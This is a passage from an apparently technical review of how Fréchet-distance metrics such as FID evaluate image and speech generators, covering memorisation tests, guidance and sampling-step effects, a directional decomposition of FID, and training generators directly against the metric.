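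FID can also favour a model that copies its training images over one that has learned to produce new ones. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, trained diffusion models on between 10 and 100,000 ImageNet images. The models copied small training sets and stopped copying as the sets grew. FID improved as the training set grew while the models were still copying, then worsened until just after copying stopped, when the samples were new but blurred. With more data, the samples became sharper and FID improved again.

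FID correctly penalized the blur, which people would also notice. But it does not reward novelty, so someone who chose among these models by FID could choose one that copied. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a related conflict within a single training run. FID fell throughout, while the model's error on test images reached its minimum earlier and then rose. A developer who used FID to decide when to stop would have trained for longer than one who used the test error.

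### How much the generators copy

Copying training images could have explained why some models did so well on FD-DINOv2 in the large human study, so Stein and colleagues looked for copies. They compared each generator's images with its training images, using a pixel distance adjusted for how close each generated image was to other training images. The adjustment is necessary because a plain picture, such as an empty sky, resembles many others without being a copy.

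Most of the CIFAR-10 generators reproduced some training images almost exactly, perhaps partly because CIFAR-10 is small and contains many duplicates. Stein and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copies on ImageNet, FFHQ or LSUN-Bedroom. Some generated ImageNet and bedroom images did show the same content as a training image with different pixels, but fewer than 0.5% of the images from DiT-XL/2 did so.

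Copying was far too rare to explain DiT-XL/2's lead on ImageNet. However, the search could not rule out subtler copying, such as combining pieces of several training images, and it covered only models from 2023 or earlier.

Stein and colleagues also tested automatic measures of copying. AuthPct is the share of generated images that are not suspiciously close to a training image. The C_T score checks whether generated images lie closer to the training images than test images do, and a negative value suggests copying. Both responded correctly when Stein and colleagues tested them on artificial sets of increasingly exact copies. But the scores of real generators hardly changed when they replaced the training images with test images, which the generators could not have copied. Both measures must therefore respond mainly to something else, which they suggest is fidelity for AuthPct and lost variety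 for C_T. They recommend searching for copies directly, although this takes more work.

*The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) tested Z_U, the statistic on which C_T is based, on 24 generators that copied essentially nothing, and Z_U flagged 10 of them as copying. The usual way of reading Z_U assumes that it averages 0 when there is no copying. But when the paper shuffled the labels that mark each real image as training or held-out, which removes any effect of copying, the average ranged from −10.8 for some models to +14.8 for another. The remedy is to compare each generator's value with its own shuffled values instead of with 0. Counting only near-duplicates also made the test better at detecting copies and less likely to mistake ordinary overfitting for copying.

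### Feature likelihood divergence

Jiralerspong and colleagues tried to include copying in the score itself. Their metric, feature likelihood divergence (FLD), uses the training set and a test set together:

1. An encoder, normally DINOv2, turns every image into a feature vector.
2. The evaluator centres a Gaussian on each generated feature vector. The average of these Gaussians is an estimate of the generator's distribution.
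3. The evaluator chooses a separate width for each Gaussian, so that the training images become as probable as possible.
4. The score measures how improbable the test images are under the result. Lower is better, and a constant shifts the scale so that a perfect generator scores about 0.

Copies do badly because of the third step. With one feature, one generated image and one training image, the width that makes the training image most probable equals the distance between the two images. If that distance is 1, a test image at a distance of 1 from the generated image has a probability density of 0.24. If the generated image is nearly a copy, at a distance of 0.1, the width shrinks to 0.1 and the density at the same test image falls below 10⁻²⁰. The copy then adds almost nothing to the probability assigned to the test set.

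Jiralerspong and colleagues also report a generalisation gap, which is FLD on the training images minus FLD on the test images. A negative gap means the generated images fit the training set better than the test set. To test it, they gradually replaced good generated CIFAR-10 images with training images, some of them blurred, cropped or otherwise altered. The FLD gap detected the copying for every type of alteration. The same gap computed with a Fréchet distance moved in roughly the right direction, but it was small and fluctuated.

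Results for real generators are harder to interpret. By the FLD gap, 20 of the 23 evaluated models were overfitting, while C_T was positive for all 23, indicating no copying. DiT-XL/2 had the most negative gap, −0.99, but Stein and colleagues' search found very few of its images close to a training image, so a negative gap is not good evidence that a model reproduces individual images. Stein and colleagues also found that a related measure from an earlier version of the metric correlated poorly with the share of copied images. Success on artificial copies is only weak evidence that a metric can detect copying by real generators, since AuthPct and C_T had also passed a test of that kind.

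As an overall score, FLD ranks the six ImageNet generators in the same order as FD-DINOv2, except that StyleGAN-XL and GigaGAN swap places. The similarity is partly by design, because FLD responds more to poor fidelity and lost variety than to copying, unless all the samples are copies.

FLD still disagrees with people about faces. On FFHQ, it ranks LDM first, at 4.63, and, like FD-DINOv2, puts StyleGAN-XL (5.94) ahead of InsGen (6.20). People found InsGen's faces the most convincing of the three. The disagreement may arise because FLD also measures variety and novelty, which those participants could not judge, but it may equally come from the DINOv2 features that FLD and FD-DINOv2 both use.

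## What guidance and sampling steps do to the scores

The guidance scale and the number of steps are settings of the sampler, the procedure that turns a trained diffusion model's predictions into images. Changing them doesn't change the model, which makes it easier to see what affects a Fréchet distance. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images from COCO captions, raising either setting tends to worsen FID, although a network trained on human preferences gives the images higher scores.

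### Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO

At each step, a guided diffusion model predicts the noise in the image twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + ω × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

Here ω is the guidance scale. At ω = 1 the sampler uses only the prediction made with the prompt, and higher values strengthen the prompt's effect on the image.

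Lee, Pak and colleagues (2025), in *Tortoise and Hare Guidance*, generated images from 30,000 COCO captions at several settings and compared them with the captioned photographs. They also averaged two scores for single images, both of which are better when higher. The CLIP score measures how similar CLIP's features of the image and the caption are. ImageReward is a network trained on human feedback to predict how much people would like an image for a given prompt.

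| Guidance scale | Steps | FID | CMMD | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50 | 8.44 | 0.567 | 25.15 | −0.286 |
| 3.5 | 50 | 9.14 | 0.542 | 25.69 | −0.092 |
| 5.5 | 50 | 12.03 | 0.562 | 26.11 | 0.072 |
| 7.5 | 50 | 14.13 | 0.589 | 26.30 | 0.148 |
| 8.5 | 50 | 14.90 | 0.603 | 26.37 | 0.174 |
| 7.5 | 35 | 13.34 | 0.572 | 26.32 | 0.127 |
| 7.5 | 20 | 13.37 | 0.562 | 26.37 | 0.101 |

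FID is best at a guidance scale of 2.5, the smallest value tested. Lee and colleagues show four images made at that setting, which have poor detail or don't fully match their captions. CMMD, which uses a different encoder and a different distance, does little better. It is best at 3.5 and then gets worse as ImageReward improves.

Extra sampling steps have a smaller effect. FID is flat from 20 to 35 steps and rises by 0.79 from 35 to 50. That rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because two evaluations at the same 50-step setting differed by only 0.08. ImageReward rises by 0.047 from 20 to 50 steps, about a tenth of its rise across the guidance scales, while the CLIP score falls slightly. The scores alone are modest evidence that the extra steps improved the images, although more steps do reduce the numerical error in each image.

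FID and ImageReward sometimes agree. At 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5, replacing the standard numerical method (DDIM) with a more accurate one, DPM-Solver-2, improved FID from 14.06 to 13.26 and ImageReward from 0.148 to 0.161.

### Whether people agree with ImageReward

ImageReward is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a website where people typed their own prompts and chose which of two generated images they preferred. ImageReward predicted these choices with 61.1% accuracy. Random guessing scored 56.8%, because a tie earned half a point, and human annotators who had not written the prompts scored 68.0%. Averaging over 30,000 images removes most of the random error in ImageReward's scores, but it would not remove a consistent bias, such as one towards saturated colours.

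On guidance, however, the preferences of the website's users matched ImageReward's scores. When both images came from an early version of the image generator SDXL, users usually preferred a guidance scale of 9 to one of 3.

Kirstain and colleagues also ranked nine models on 100 COCO captions, once by FID and once by human preference. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.90, with better FIDs ranked higher, so people tended to prefer the models with worse FIDs. One likely cause is guidance, since high guidance scales worsen FID but usually produce images that people find more pleasing.

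The correlation is too strong to dismiss easily, although it covers only nine models and the annotators were friends and colleagues of the researchers. It is a correlation with overall preference, which depends on more than realism.

Podell, English and colleagues (2023) report in *SDXL* that their model had a worse FID on COCO than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, even though users preferred its images. Asked to pick their favourite of four images, one from each version of the model, users chose SDXL with an extra refinement stage 48.4% of the time, SDXL alone 36.9%, Stable Diffusion 1.5 7.9% and Stable Diffusion 2.1 6.7%.

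SDXL was also a larger network with different training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sampler. Resolution may also have contributed. SDXL generates images of about 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and FID software shrinks them to 299 × 299 before passing them to Inception, which removes much of the added detail. That could explain why FID didn't improve, but not why it got worse.

Podell and colleagues concluded that FID was unsuitable for large text-to-image models but still reasonable for models trained on ImageNet, because Inception was also trained on ImageNet. Stein and colleagues' real-or-fake test gives little support to the second claim, because FID did not track people's judgements on ImageNet.

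### Splitting the distance by direction

To find out what drives FID up on COCO, Lee and Kim split the distance into contributions from different directions in feature space. Their method starts from the picture of FD as the cheapest way of reshaping one heap of sand into another. For two Gaussians, a formula gives the best destination for a grain at position x:

T(x) = μg + A(x − μr), where A = Σr^−½ (Σr^½ Σg Σr^½)^½ Σr^−½

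The map T moves the mean of the real features to the mean of the generated ones, and the matrix A stretches or shrinks the real features so that their covariance becomes Σg. With one feature, A is σg/σr. In the earlier example, where N(0, 1) becomes N(1, 4), A is 2 and T(x) is 1 + 2x.

Each grain's displacement, x − T(x), is a list of 2,048 numbers for Inception features, and FD is the average of its squared length. To keep track of direction, Lee and Kim compute a matrix of average products:

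M = E[(x − T(x))(x − T(x))ᵀ]

A direction in feature space is a vector w of length 1. A grain's movement along it is wᵀ(x − T(x)), and the average square of that movement is the directional Fréchet distance:

FD(w) = wᵀMw

The contributions add up because of Pythagoras' theorem. The squared length of a displacement is the sum of its squared components along any complete set of perpendicular directions, so the averages of those squares add up to FD.

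Writing M out shows that this total is the familiar formula. With δ = μr − μg and I for the identity matrix,

M = δδᵀ + (I − A)Σr(I − A)

The directional distances sum to the trace of M, which is |δ|² + Tr(Σr) − 2Tr(AΣr) + Tr(AΣrA). Since AΣrA = Σg and Tr(AΣr) = Tr((Σr^½ Σg Σr^½)^½), this is the standard expression for FD.

Suppose the example has a second, independent feature with the same distribution in both sets. M then has a 2 in its first diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, so the first feature contributes 2 to the total and the second contributes 0. If we measure along the two directions at 45° to the feature axes, each contributes 1. The total is the same, but we can no longer see that only one feature changed. Lee and Kim avoid this by using the eigenvectors of M. The first, e₁, is the direction with the largest FD(w), and each later one has the largest FD(w) among directions perpendicular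 to all the earlier ones.

A direction can contribute a lot to the total even when the two sets look the same along it. For example, the two features with correlation 0.6 in the real images and −0.6 in the generated ones each have the same mean and variance in both sets. Each still contributes 0.4 to the total of 0.8, because points have to move to reverse the correlation. Lee and Kim therefore also report how the means and variances differ along each direction.

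### One direction behind most of the rise

Lee and Kim measured an FID of 14.6 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO, using 50 sampling steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. The first direction accounts for 24.0% of that FID, or about 3.5 points, and the next two account for 3.8% and 2.5%. If the distance were spread evenly, each of the 2,048 directions would account for about 0.05%.

The first direction is almost exactly the line between the centres of the two clouds (cosine 0.99), so it mainly represents the average difference between the generated images and the photographs. The next two directions reflect differences in spread. The generated features have 0.56 times the variance of the real ones along the second direction and 1.16 times along the third.

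Lee and Kim then generated images with 15 to 50 steps, in increments of 5. They kept the directions from the 50-step comparison and fitted a straight line to each direction's contribution as a function of the total FID. The slopes add up to 1, so each slope is that direction's share of the change in FID. The slope is 0.66 for the first direction, 0.03 for the second and 0.02 for the third.

So the first direction alone accounts for two thirds of the net rise. Together, the contributions of the first 440 or so directions grow by 1.62 times the net rise, while those of the remaining directions shrink by 0.62 times the net rise. The first direction accounts for about 41% of the combined growth in those 440 directions.

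### How well the direction matches its name

A direction in Inception features has no obvious meaning, so Lee and Kim described e₁ using 24 photographic concepts. They defined each concept by two opposing sets of phrases, such as descriptions of a clean single subject and of a cluttered scene. For each concept, they used CLIP to find the 10% of COCO photographs that best matched each set, and took the difference between the two groups' average Inception features as the concept's direction. They then approximated e₁ by a weighted combination of as few concept directions as possible.

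"Composition simplicity" had by far the largest weight, 0.55, followed by depth of field at 0.12 and furniture at 0.08. Along e₁, the generated images are shifted from the photographs towards simplicity by 0.58 standard deviations at 15 steps and 0.69 at 50. Lee and Kim conclude that extra steps raise FID mainly because the average image moves towards simple pictures of a single subject and away from COCO's busy scenes.

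The calculation that one direction, e₁, carries most of the net rise is solid, but the name given to that direction is less certain. The weighted combination has a cosine of 0.74 with e₁, so it accounts for about 55% of e₁ (the square of 0.74). The simplicity direction alone has a cosine of 0.67 with e₁, and Lee and Kim measured its contribution as 10.9% of FID and 39% of the rise with steps. Cautiously stated, about two fifths of the rise lies along a direction built to represent simplicity, and two thirds lies along e₁, which resembles it.

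The unexplained part of e₁ could include visual flaws. All the concept directions come from comparisons between real photographs, and none of the 24 concepts describes distorted hands, smeared textures or other signs that an image is generated.

DINOv2 features gave a similar but weaker result. Their first direction accounts for 14.0% of the distance, and simplicity is again the dominant concept. The generated images are 2.2 standard deviations towards the simple side, a much larger shift than with Inception. But the cosine is only 0.41, so the concepts account for about 17% of the direction. This suggests the shift is not peculiar to Inception, but it adds little support for the direction's name.

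Lee and Kim tested the decomposition on video using differences they had introduced themselves. They blurred 2,048 real clips, once with the same motion blur on every frame and once with a new random blur on each frame, which made the clips flicker. Comparing the original clips with the steadily blurred ones gave an "appearance" direction, and comparing the two blurred sets gave a "flicker" direction. They then measured how much of the distance between the original and flickering clips lay along each direction. With I3D, the action-recognition network that evaluators usually use for video, the shares were 33% for appearance and 2% for flicker. With VideoMAE-v2, which first learned from unlabelled video, they were 6% and 47%. The decomposition can therefore show what an encoder responds to, most convincingly when the directions come from a controlled change.

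### Why more accurate sampling might move images away from COCO

Guidance may explain why reducing numerical error with extra sampling steps makes generated images less like real ones. A guided sampler exaggerates the prompt's influence at every step, so it moves towards a different distribution from the one the model learned. Extra steps approximate this altered target more accurately, which increases the distance if the target is simpler and tidier than COCO.

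If this is right, the rise should shrink or disappear without guidance. None of the step sweeps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 tests this, because they all use a guidance scale of 7.5.

### The same change against six reference sets

Extra steps can improve FID against other reference sets. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* repeated the sweep from 15 to 50 steps with six sets, generating images from each set's own captions or class names. Flickr30K contains captioned everyday photographs, like COCO. MJHQ-30K contains attractive images generated by Midjourney, and CelebA-HQ and FFHQ contain faces. The last two columns of the table give R², the share of the variation in FID that a straight-line fit to precision or recall explains.

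| Reference set | FID with more steps | R² with precision | R² with recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | worsens | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Flickr30K | worsens | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | worsens | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| MJHQ-30K | nearly flat | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| CelebA-HQ | improves | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| FFHQ | improves | 0.99 | 0.67 |

FID follows recall (diversity) more closely than precision (fidelity) on the three sets of varied photographs, but follows precision more closely on the faces. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, or the Fréchet distance with KID, did not remove this dependence on the reference set.

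The paper attributes the difference to how tightly packed a reference set's features are and how many directions they spread over. Packing accounts for 71% of the variation in trends between datasets, and spread accounts for 66%. But these figures depend heavily on the contrast between the two face datasets and the other four. The explanation doesn't fit those four well. COCO's features are slightly more tightly packed than those of MJHQ-30K, which should make its trend more favourable, yet FID worsens on COCO and stays nearly flat on MJHQ-30K.

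Lee and Kim's decomposition explains this more directly. Extra steps moved the average generated image in a similar direction for all six datasets, with pairwise cosines between 0.52 and 0.88. Along the first eigenvector, it moved away from COCO, Flickr30K, ImageNet and MJHQ-30K but towards the two face datasets. Extra steps also reduced the contributions of the many minor directions by a similar amount on every dataset. On MJHQ-30K, this cancelled the increase along the main directions.

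A portrait is already a simple picture of one subject, so a shift towards simplicity could plausibly bring generated faces closer to real ones, although Lee and Kim did not report the direction of the shift for the face datasets. All these results come from one generator, and others may not shift in the same way. The three papers with Stable Diffusion 1.5 sweeps also share a first author.

### Speech and images from one model

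Bethune and colleagues found a similar conflict for audio in their tri-modal model, which generates speech and images from text. They varied one sampler setting at a time and scored the speech against both their training data and LibriSpeech-PC. As they raised the guidance scale, a speech recogniser made fewer errors on the generated speech but FAD got worse, so the best setting depends on whether clear words or a good FAD matters more.

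They interpret the worse FAD as a loss of audio fidelity. That may be correct, but FAD also rises when variety falls, and stronger guidance could have narrowed the range of voices. The sweep included no listener ratings and no separate measure of variety, so it can't show which explanation is right.

The best temperature and top-p settings also depended on the metric. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses among possible tokens, and top-p limits the choice to the most probable ones. Besides FAD and word error rate, Bethune and colleagues used four automatic ratings, including production quality and how enjoyable the content is. No single combination of settings was best on every metric, but the trends were broadly the same on both datasets.

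For images, FID and FD-DINOv2 mostly agreed. Both were best at intermediate guidance scales and temperatures, and at high top-p. Both also improved with more sampling steps, though each added step helped less.

This is the reverse of what happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO, possibly because of how the model generates images. Each image consists of 1,024 tokens. With 1,024 steps, the model reveals about one token at a time, based on all the earlier ones. With fewer steps, it picks several tokens at once, independently of each other, which can produce combinations that do not fit together. The reference sets also differ, since Bethune and colleagues used their training data and CC12M, which is part of it.

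The metrics agreed even more closely on the choice of masking schedule, which determines how the share of hidden tokens varies across training examples. Bethune and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters using each of four schedules, and scored each version at guidance scales from 1 to 10. The polynomial schedule gave the best image scores on both FID and FD-DINOv2, for both reference sets, at guidance scales of 7 to 9. It also gave the best speech scores on all six audio metrics, but at guidance scales between 1 and 3.

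The metrics probably agree about the schedule and disagree about guidance because a better-trained model can improve in every respect at once, whereas guidance often trades one quality for another. Nobody rated these images, and agreement between FID and FD-DINOv2 is not evidence that people would agree with them. On COCO, both scores can get worse as ImageReward improves.

### Whether FID is right to get worse

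A defender of FID can reply that these experiments reveal no fault in the metric. FID compares two sets of images, and a set can move away from the reference while each image in it becomes more attractive. On this view, it is a mistake to read FID as a measure of individual image quality.

The reply has good support in the case of guidance. When Stein and colleagues increased the guidance of DiT-XL/2, people found its images more convincing, but most of the variety within each class disappeared. ImageReward also scores one image at a time, so it cannot detect this loss of variety.

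Lost variety explains only part of the effect of sampling steps on FID. FID on COCO follows recall, but in the decomposition most of the net rise comes from a shift in the average image, and less from a narrower spread. That shift is still a real difference from COCO. A developer who needs synthetic street scenes to train a robot would want the clutter of real photographs, so FID's penalty for overly tidy images would be appropriate, though someone making illustrations might prefer tidy images.

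The reply defends FID as a measure of distance from a particular reference set, but it does not justify using FID to check that a faster sampler has preserved image quality. Lee and Kim point out that researchers often accept faster samplers when FID stays the same or falls. Selective Guidance, one of the methods Lee and colleagues compared, saves time by skipping some guidance calculations. At 50 steps, it reduced network evaluations from 100 to 70 and improved FID from 14.13 to 12.90, but ImageReward fell from 0.148 to −0.067, and the CLIP score fell too.

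Researchers can also be too quick to dismiss an unfavourable FID. Lee and colleagues propose a shortcut that had an FID of 14.23 with 70 evaluations. Ordinary sampling with the same number of evaluations (35 steps) had a better FID of 13.34. They give this result little weight, partly because FID may not reflect perceived quality, and note that their shortcut reproduces the 50-step images more closely, pixel by pixel. But ordinary sampling also had the better ImageReward (0.127 compared with 0.116), CLIP score and CMMD. FID agreed with these three measures, so its known conflict with ImageReward was no reason to dismiss it here.

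## Generators trained to lower the score

A developer can train a generator to lower a Fréchet distance directly, instead of adjusting the generator's settings to get a good score. This tests how well the metric matches human judgement, because a score that captured everything people notice would fall only when the images improved. Yang and colleagues made such training practical in April 2026 with a method called FD-loss. The method can clearly improve a generator, but later experiments found that some visible faults also lower FID.

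### Estimating the distance during training

Software can differentiate the Fréchet formula, so it can calculate how a small change to each generated image would change the distance. It can then use these rates of change, called gradients, to adjust the generator's weights to lower the distance.

A single training batch has too few images to estimate the covariance well. Yang and colleagues update the generator after each batch of 1,024 images, whose feature vectors can vary around their mean in at most 1,023 directions. The estimated variance is therefore zero in at least 1,025 of Inception's 2,048 directions, however varied the generator's output is. Using 50,000 images per update would give a usable covariance, but computing gradients through all of them would take far too much memory and time. When Yang and colleagues trained the one-step generator pMF-B on single-batch estimates, its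 FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84.

FD-loss computes its statistics over many images but passes gradients through only a small share of them. In one version, a queue holds the features of the latest 50,000 generated images. At each update, the features of 1,024 new images replace the oldest 1,024. The loss is the Fréchet distance between the mean and covariance of the whole queue and the stored statistics of real images. It treats the older features as constants, so gradients pass only through the new batch.

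The other version replaces the queue with running averages of the features and of their pairwise products, which together give the covariance. At each update, it multiplies the old averages by 0.999 and adds 0.001 times the new batch's averages. Both versions start from the statistics of images the generator made before this training. The encoder stays fixed throughout.

With Inception as the encoder, the queue lowered pMF-B's FID to 0.89 and the running average lowered it to 0.81. A queue of 500,000 features also improved FID, to 1.22. But it worsened the average FDr over six encoders from 13.70 to 17.67. (FDr is the distance divided by that of real validation photographs.)

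Yang and colleagues blame outdated features from earlier versions of the generator, but that can't be the whole explanation. The running average works better even though its images are older, with an average age of about 1,000 updates compared with about 240 in the long queue.

### Training in one encoder, scoring in another

Yang and colleagues then trained copies of pMF-B with different encoders and scored each copy with all six. The table gives FID, the FDr in the other five encoders, the average FDr over all six, and the Inception Score.

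| Encoder used in training | FID | ConvNeXt-v2 | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP 2 | CLIP | Average FDr | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (real validation photographs) | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 232.2 |
| None (original pMF-B) | 3.31 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 | 254.6 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 | 294.5 |
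| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 | 281.0 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 | 347.1 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 | 344.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 | 399.4 |
| SigLIP 2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 | 307.8 |

Training on Inception features cut FID by 76%, the DINOv2 ratio by 26% and the CLIP ratio by 10%. All the ratios fell, so the training did more than exploit quirks of Inception, but most of the improvement in FID did not carry over to the other encoders.

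Training on DINOv2 features cut the DINOv2 ratio to 2.11 but worsened FID to 4.89. Yang and colleagues take results like this as evidence that FID can misrank image quality. In their sample images, objects generated by the models trained on newer encoders have better structure than those from the Inception-trained model, even though the newer-encoder models have much worse FIDs.

The FIDs may also have worsened because the generated images lost variety. Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP 2 raised the Inception Score to between 344 and 399, compared with 232 for real photographs. The images may therefore be more typical of their classes than real photographs are, as happens with strong guidance. If so, part of the rise in FID would be a fair penalty for the lost variety. Measuring recall for these versions would help to show how large that part is.

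### The lowest FIDs

After longer training on Inception features, the largest models of three generator families each reached an FID of 0.72. Vashist and colleagues, in their own evaluation, measured a higher FID of 0.85 for 50,000 random photographs from the training set.

The 0.85 is almost entirely sampling bias, and a generator can have a smaller bias than a random set of photographs. Yang and colleagues generated exactly 50 images per class, so the class counts did not vary by chance. Differences between the two evaluations could also explain part of the gap.

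FID no longer separates the three models, but distances computed with other encoders do. The average FDr is 4.86 for pMF-H, 6.01 for iMF-XL and 10.18 for JiT-H. JiT-H was originally a diffusion model that used 50 sampling steps, and FD-loss turned it into a one-step generator. Its FID improved from 1.97 to 0.72, but its average FDr worsened from 7.66 to 10.18. The two smaller JiT models showed the same pattern.

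This comparison puts the one-step versions at a disadvantage, because the originals used up to 200 network evaluations per image. Without further training, the medium-sized JiT-L has an FID of 291.59 when it generates in one step, and its images make no sense. Training on Inception features recovered most of the lost quality. But the retrained one-step models score better than the 50-step originals only on FID, and worse on the average over six encoders.

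In a deliberate stress test, Yang and colleagues optimised Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times their usual one, so each update changed the weights much more. The model reached an Inception Score of 660 and an FID of 2.09, better than pMF-B's original 3.31, but its images had clear artefacts and unnatural colours, and its average FDr was 50.66. The noise images that Chen fitted to Inception statistics are a more extreme case, because nothing required them to look like photographs. Ordinary FD-loss training starts from a good generator and changes it slowly, which probably limits such failures.

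### What people compared

In Yang and colleagues' preference test, 17 participants cast 2,929 valid votes. One part of the test showed them two grids of images from the same generator, one made before FD-loss training and one after. Both versions started from the same random noise, which made their images easy to compare. People preferred the trained version in all three generator families.

The other part compared three generators with real validation photographs. Participants preferred the photographs even to images from the best generator, the trained pMF-H. They cast an average of about 170 votes each, so the results reflect the tastes of a small group, but both findings are plausible.

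Every FD-loss model in the study was trained on the combination of SigLIP 2, Inception and MAE, so nobody judged a model trained on Inception alone. The claim that the model with the lowest FID does not look best therefore rests on sample figures and on distances in other encoders. The study also can't show that the average FDr predicts preferences better than FID does. The combined training lowered both scores in every family, so both correctly predicted that people would prefer the trained versions.

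Another problem with using the average FDr to evaluate these models is that three of its six encoders were also training targets. For pMF-H, the average fell by 72%, from 6.87 to 1.89. Over the three encoders not used in training (ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP), it fell by 56%, from 6.09 to 2.69. The improvement is still large, but the full average exaggerates it. The MAE ratio fell to 0.35, so by this measure the generated images were closer to the training set than real photographs are. People preferred the photographs, so MAE features, like Inception features, can be misleading once a generator is trained on them.

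Later papers have adopted the averaged ratio, but the set of encoders varies. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) reports the six-encoder average and a five-encoder version that omits ConvNeXt-v2, so readers need to check which encoders an average includes. *RepFlow* (2026) avoids the overlap between training and evaluation by applying FD-loss to features from its own network, which is not one of the six evaluation encoders.

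### Noise that lowers FID

In August 2026, Gao and colleagues froze pMF-B and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, solely to lower FID. The pattern left visible fine-grained artefacts, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, an improvement that would normally suggest a better generator.

Gao and colleagues found a similar conflict while training JiT-B on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 updates, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% and the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. They call this "Fréchet hacking", meaning that the generator keeps improving on the target score while its images stay the same or get worse in other respects. The CLIP result alone is modest evidence of this, because the rise is small and CLIP is also an imperfect measure of how images look. The noise experiment is stronger evidence because the damage is clearly visible in the sample images.

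One reason such failures are possible is that the Fréchet distance rewards an image for its effect on the whole set, which may differ from how realistic the image is. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) turns this effect into a reward for each image. The reward is the rate at which FID falls as the image gains weight in the generated set. With one feature, an image with feature value x gets

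reward = −2(μg − μr)(x − μg) − (1 − σr/σg)[(x − μg)² − σg²]

In the first worked example, the real feature follows N(0, 1) and the generated feature follows N(1, 4). The reward is then 2 − 2(x − 1) − (x − 1)²/2. An image at 0, the most common real value, has a reward of 3.5, while an image at −1 has the maximum reward of 4. The less typical image has the higher reward because it does more to lower the generated mean, which is too high. The noise pattern can likewise lower FID if it moves the mean or covariance of the generated features toward those of the real features, whatever it does to the pictures.

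### Training the encoder against the generator

Gao and colleagues argue that the cause is the fixed encoder, because training against it does not penalise faults that barely affect its features. Their method, AdvFD, keeps the three fixed encoders of the combined training and adds a trainable copy of Inception. The generator is trained to lower the Fréchet distance in all four. After every second generator update, the trainable encoder is updated to increase the distance between real and generated images, so the two are trained against each other, as in a GAN.

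To stop the encoder from raising the distance just by inflating its features, AdvFD whitens them, using the mean and covariance of the real ones:

whitened feature = Σr^−½ (feature − μr)

After whitening, the real features have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the whitened generated features, the distance becomes |μ|² + Tr(I + Σ − 2Σ^½).

In the same example, multiplying the features by 10 would raise the plain distance from 2 to 200. The whitened distance would stay at 2, because whitening divides by the standard deviation of the real features, which would now be 10. In practice, whitening removes the effect of scale only approximately, because AdvFD estimates the real statistics with a running average and adds a small constant to the covariance for stability. Without whitening, training JiT-B failed, with an FID of 10.69 and an average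 FDr of 58.50.

Training JiT-B using AdvFD with whitening gave an FID of 0.79, compared with 1.00 for ordinary FD-loss. The average FDr over the three encoders not used in training also fell, from 8.45 to 6.03. Adding a frozen copy of Inception made both scores worse than ordinary FD-loss did, so the gain came from updating the encoder.

Gao and colleagues also ran ordinary FD-loss for longer, to match AdvFD's computing time, and FID rose from 1.00 to 1.71. This failure differs from Fréchet hacking because the target score itself got worse.

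Gao and colleagues did not run a human study, so the evidence that AdvFD's images look better consists of selected samples and Fréchet distances. The distances computed with encoders not used in training make it less likely that AdvFD merely exploits its training encoders, but they don't show whether people would notice the improvement.

### Matching more than one mean and covariance

*Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) changes the summary of the features instead of the encoder. Its method, MGFlow, describes the real features with several Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance. It assigns the generated images to these Gaussians in the same proportions as the real ones, which stops the generator from neglecting some groups of images. The best version measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead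 of the Fréchet formula.

The table compares three training methods that use the same fixed encoders. "Unused" is the average FDr over ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP.

| Training method | JiT-B, FID | JiT-B, unused | JiT-H, FID | JiT-H, unused | pMF-L, FID | pMF-L, unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.71 | 15.06 | 1.97 | 9.07 | 2.72 | 7.62 |
| FD-loss | 1.00 | 8.45 | 0.75 | 4.44 | 0.78 | 2.72 |
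| AdvFD | 0.79 | 6.03 | 0.72 | 2.93 | 0.77 | 2.57 |
| MGFlow | 1.28 | 5.70 | 0.94 | 2.57 | 1.16 | 2.24 |

MGFlow has the worst FID of the three methods but the best average across encoders not used in training. The same holds for the other three models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Its worse FID is expected because the other two methods minimise FID directly. Its better average suggests that matching a single mean and covariance leaves differences that show up in other encoders. Without human ratings, it is unclear which method's images people would prefer.

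The choice of encoder still seems to matter more than how its features are summarised. In a short experiment with Inception alone, pMF-B's average FDr fell from 13.05 to about 11.3 when several Gaussians replaced the single one. In Yang and colleagues' longer experiment, adding SigLIP 2 and MAE to Inception lowered it from 10.81 to 4.20, although those two encoders also count towards the average.

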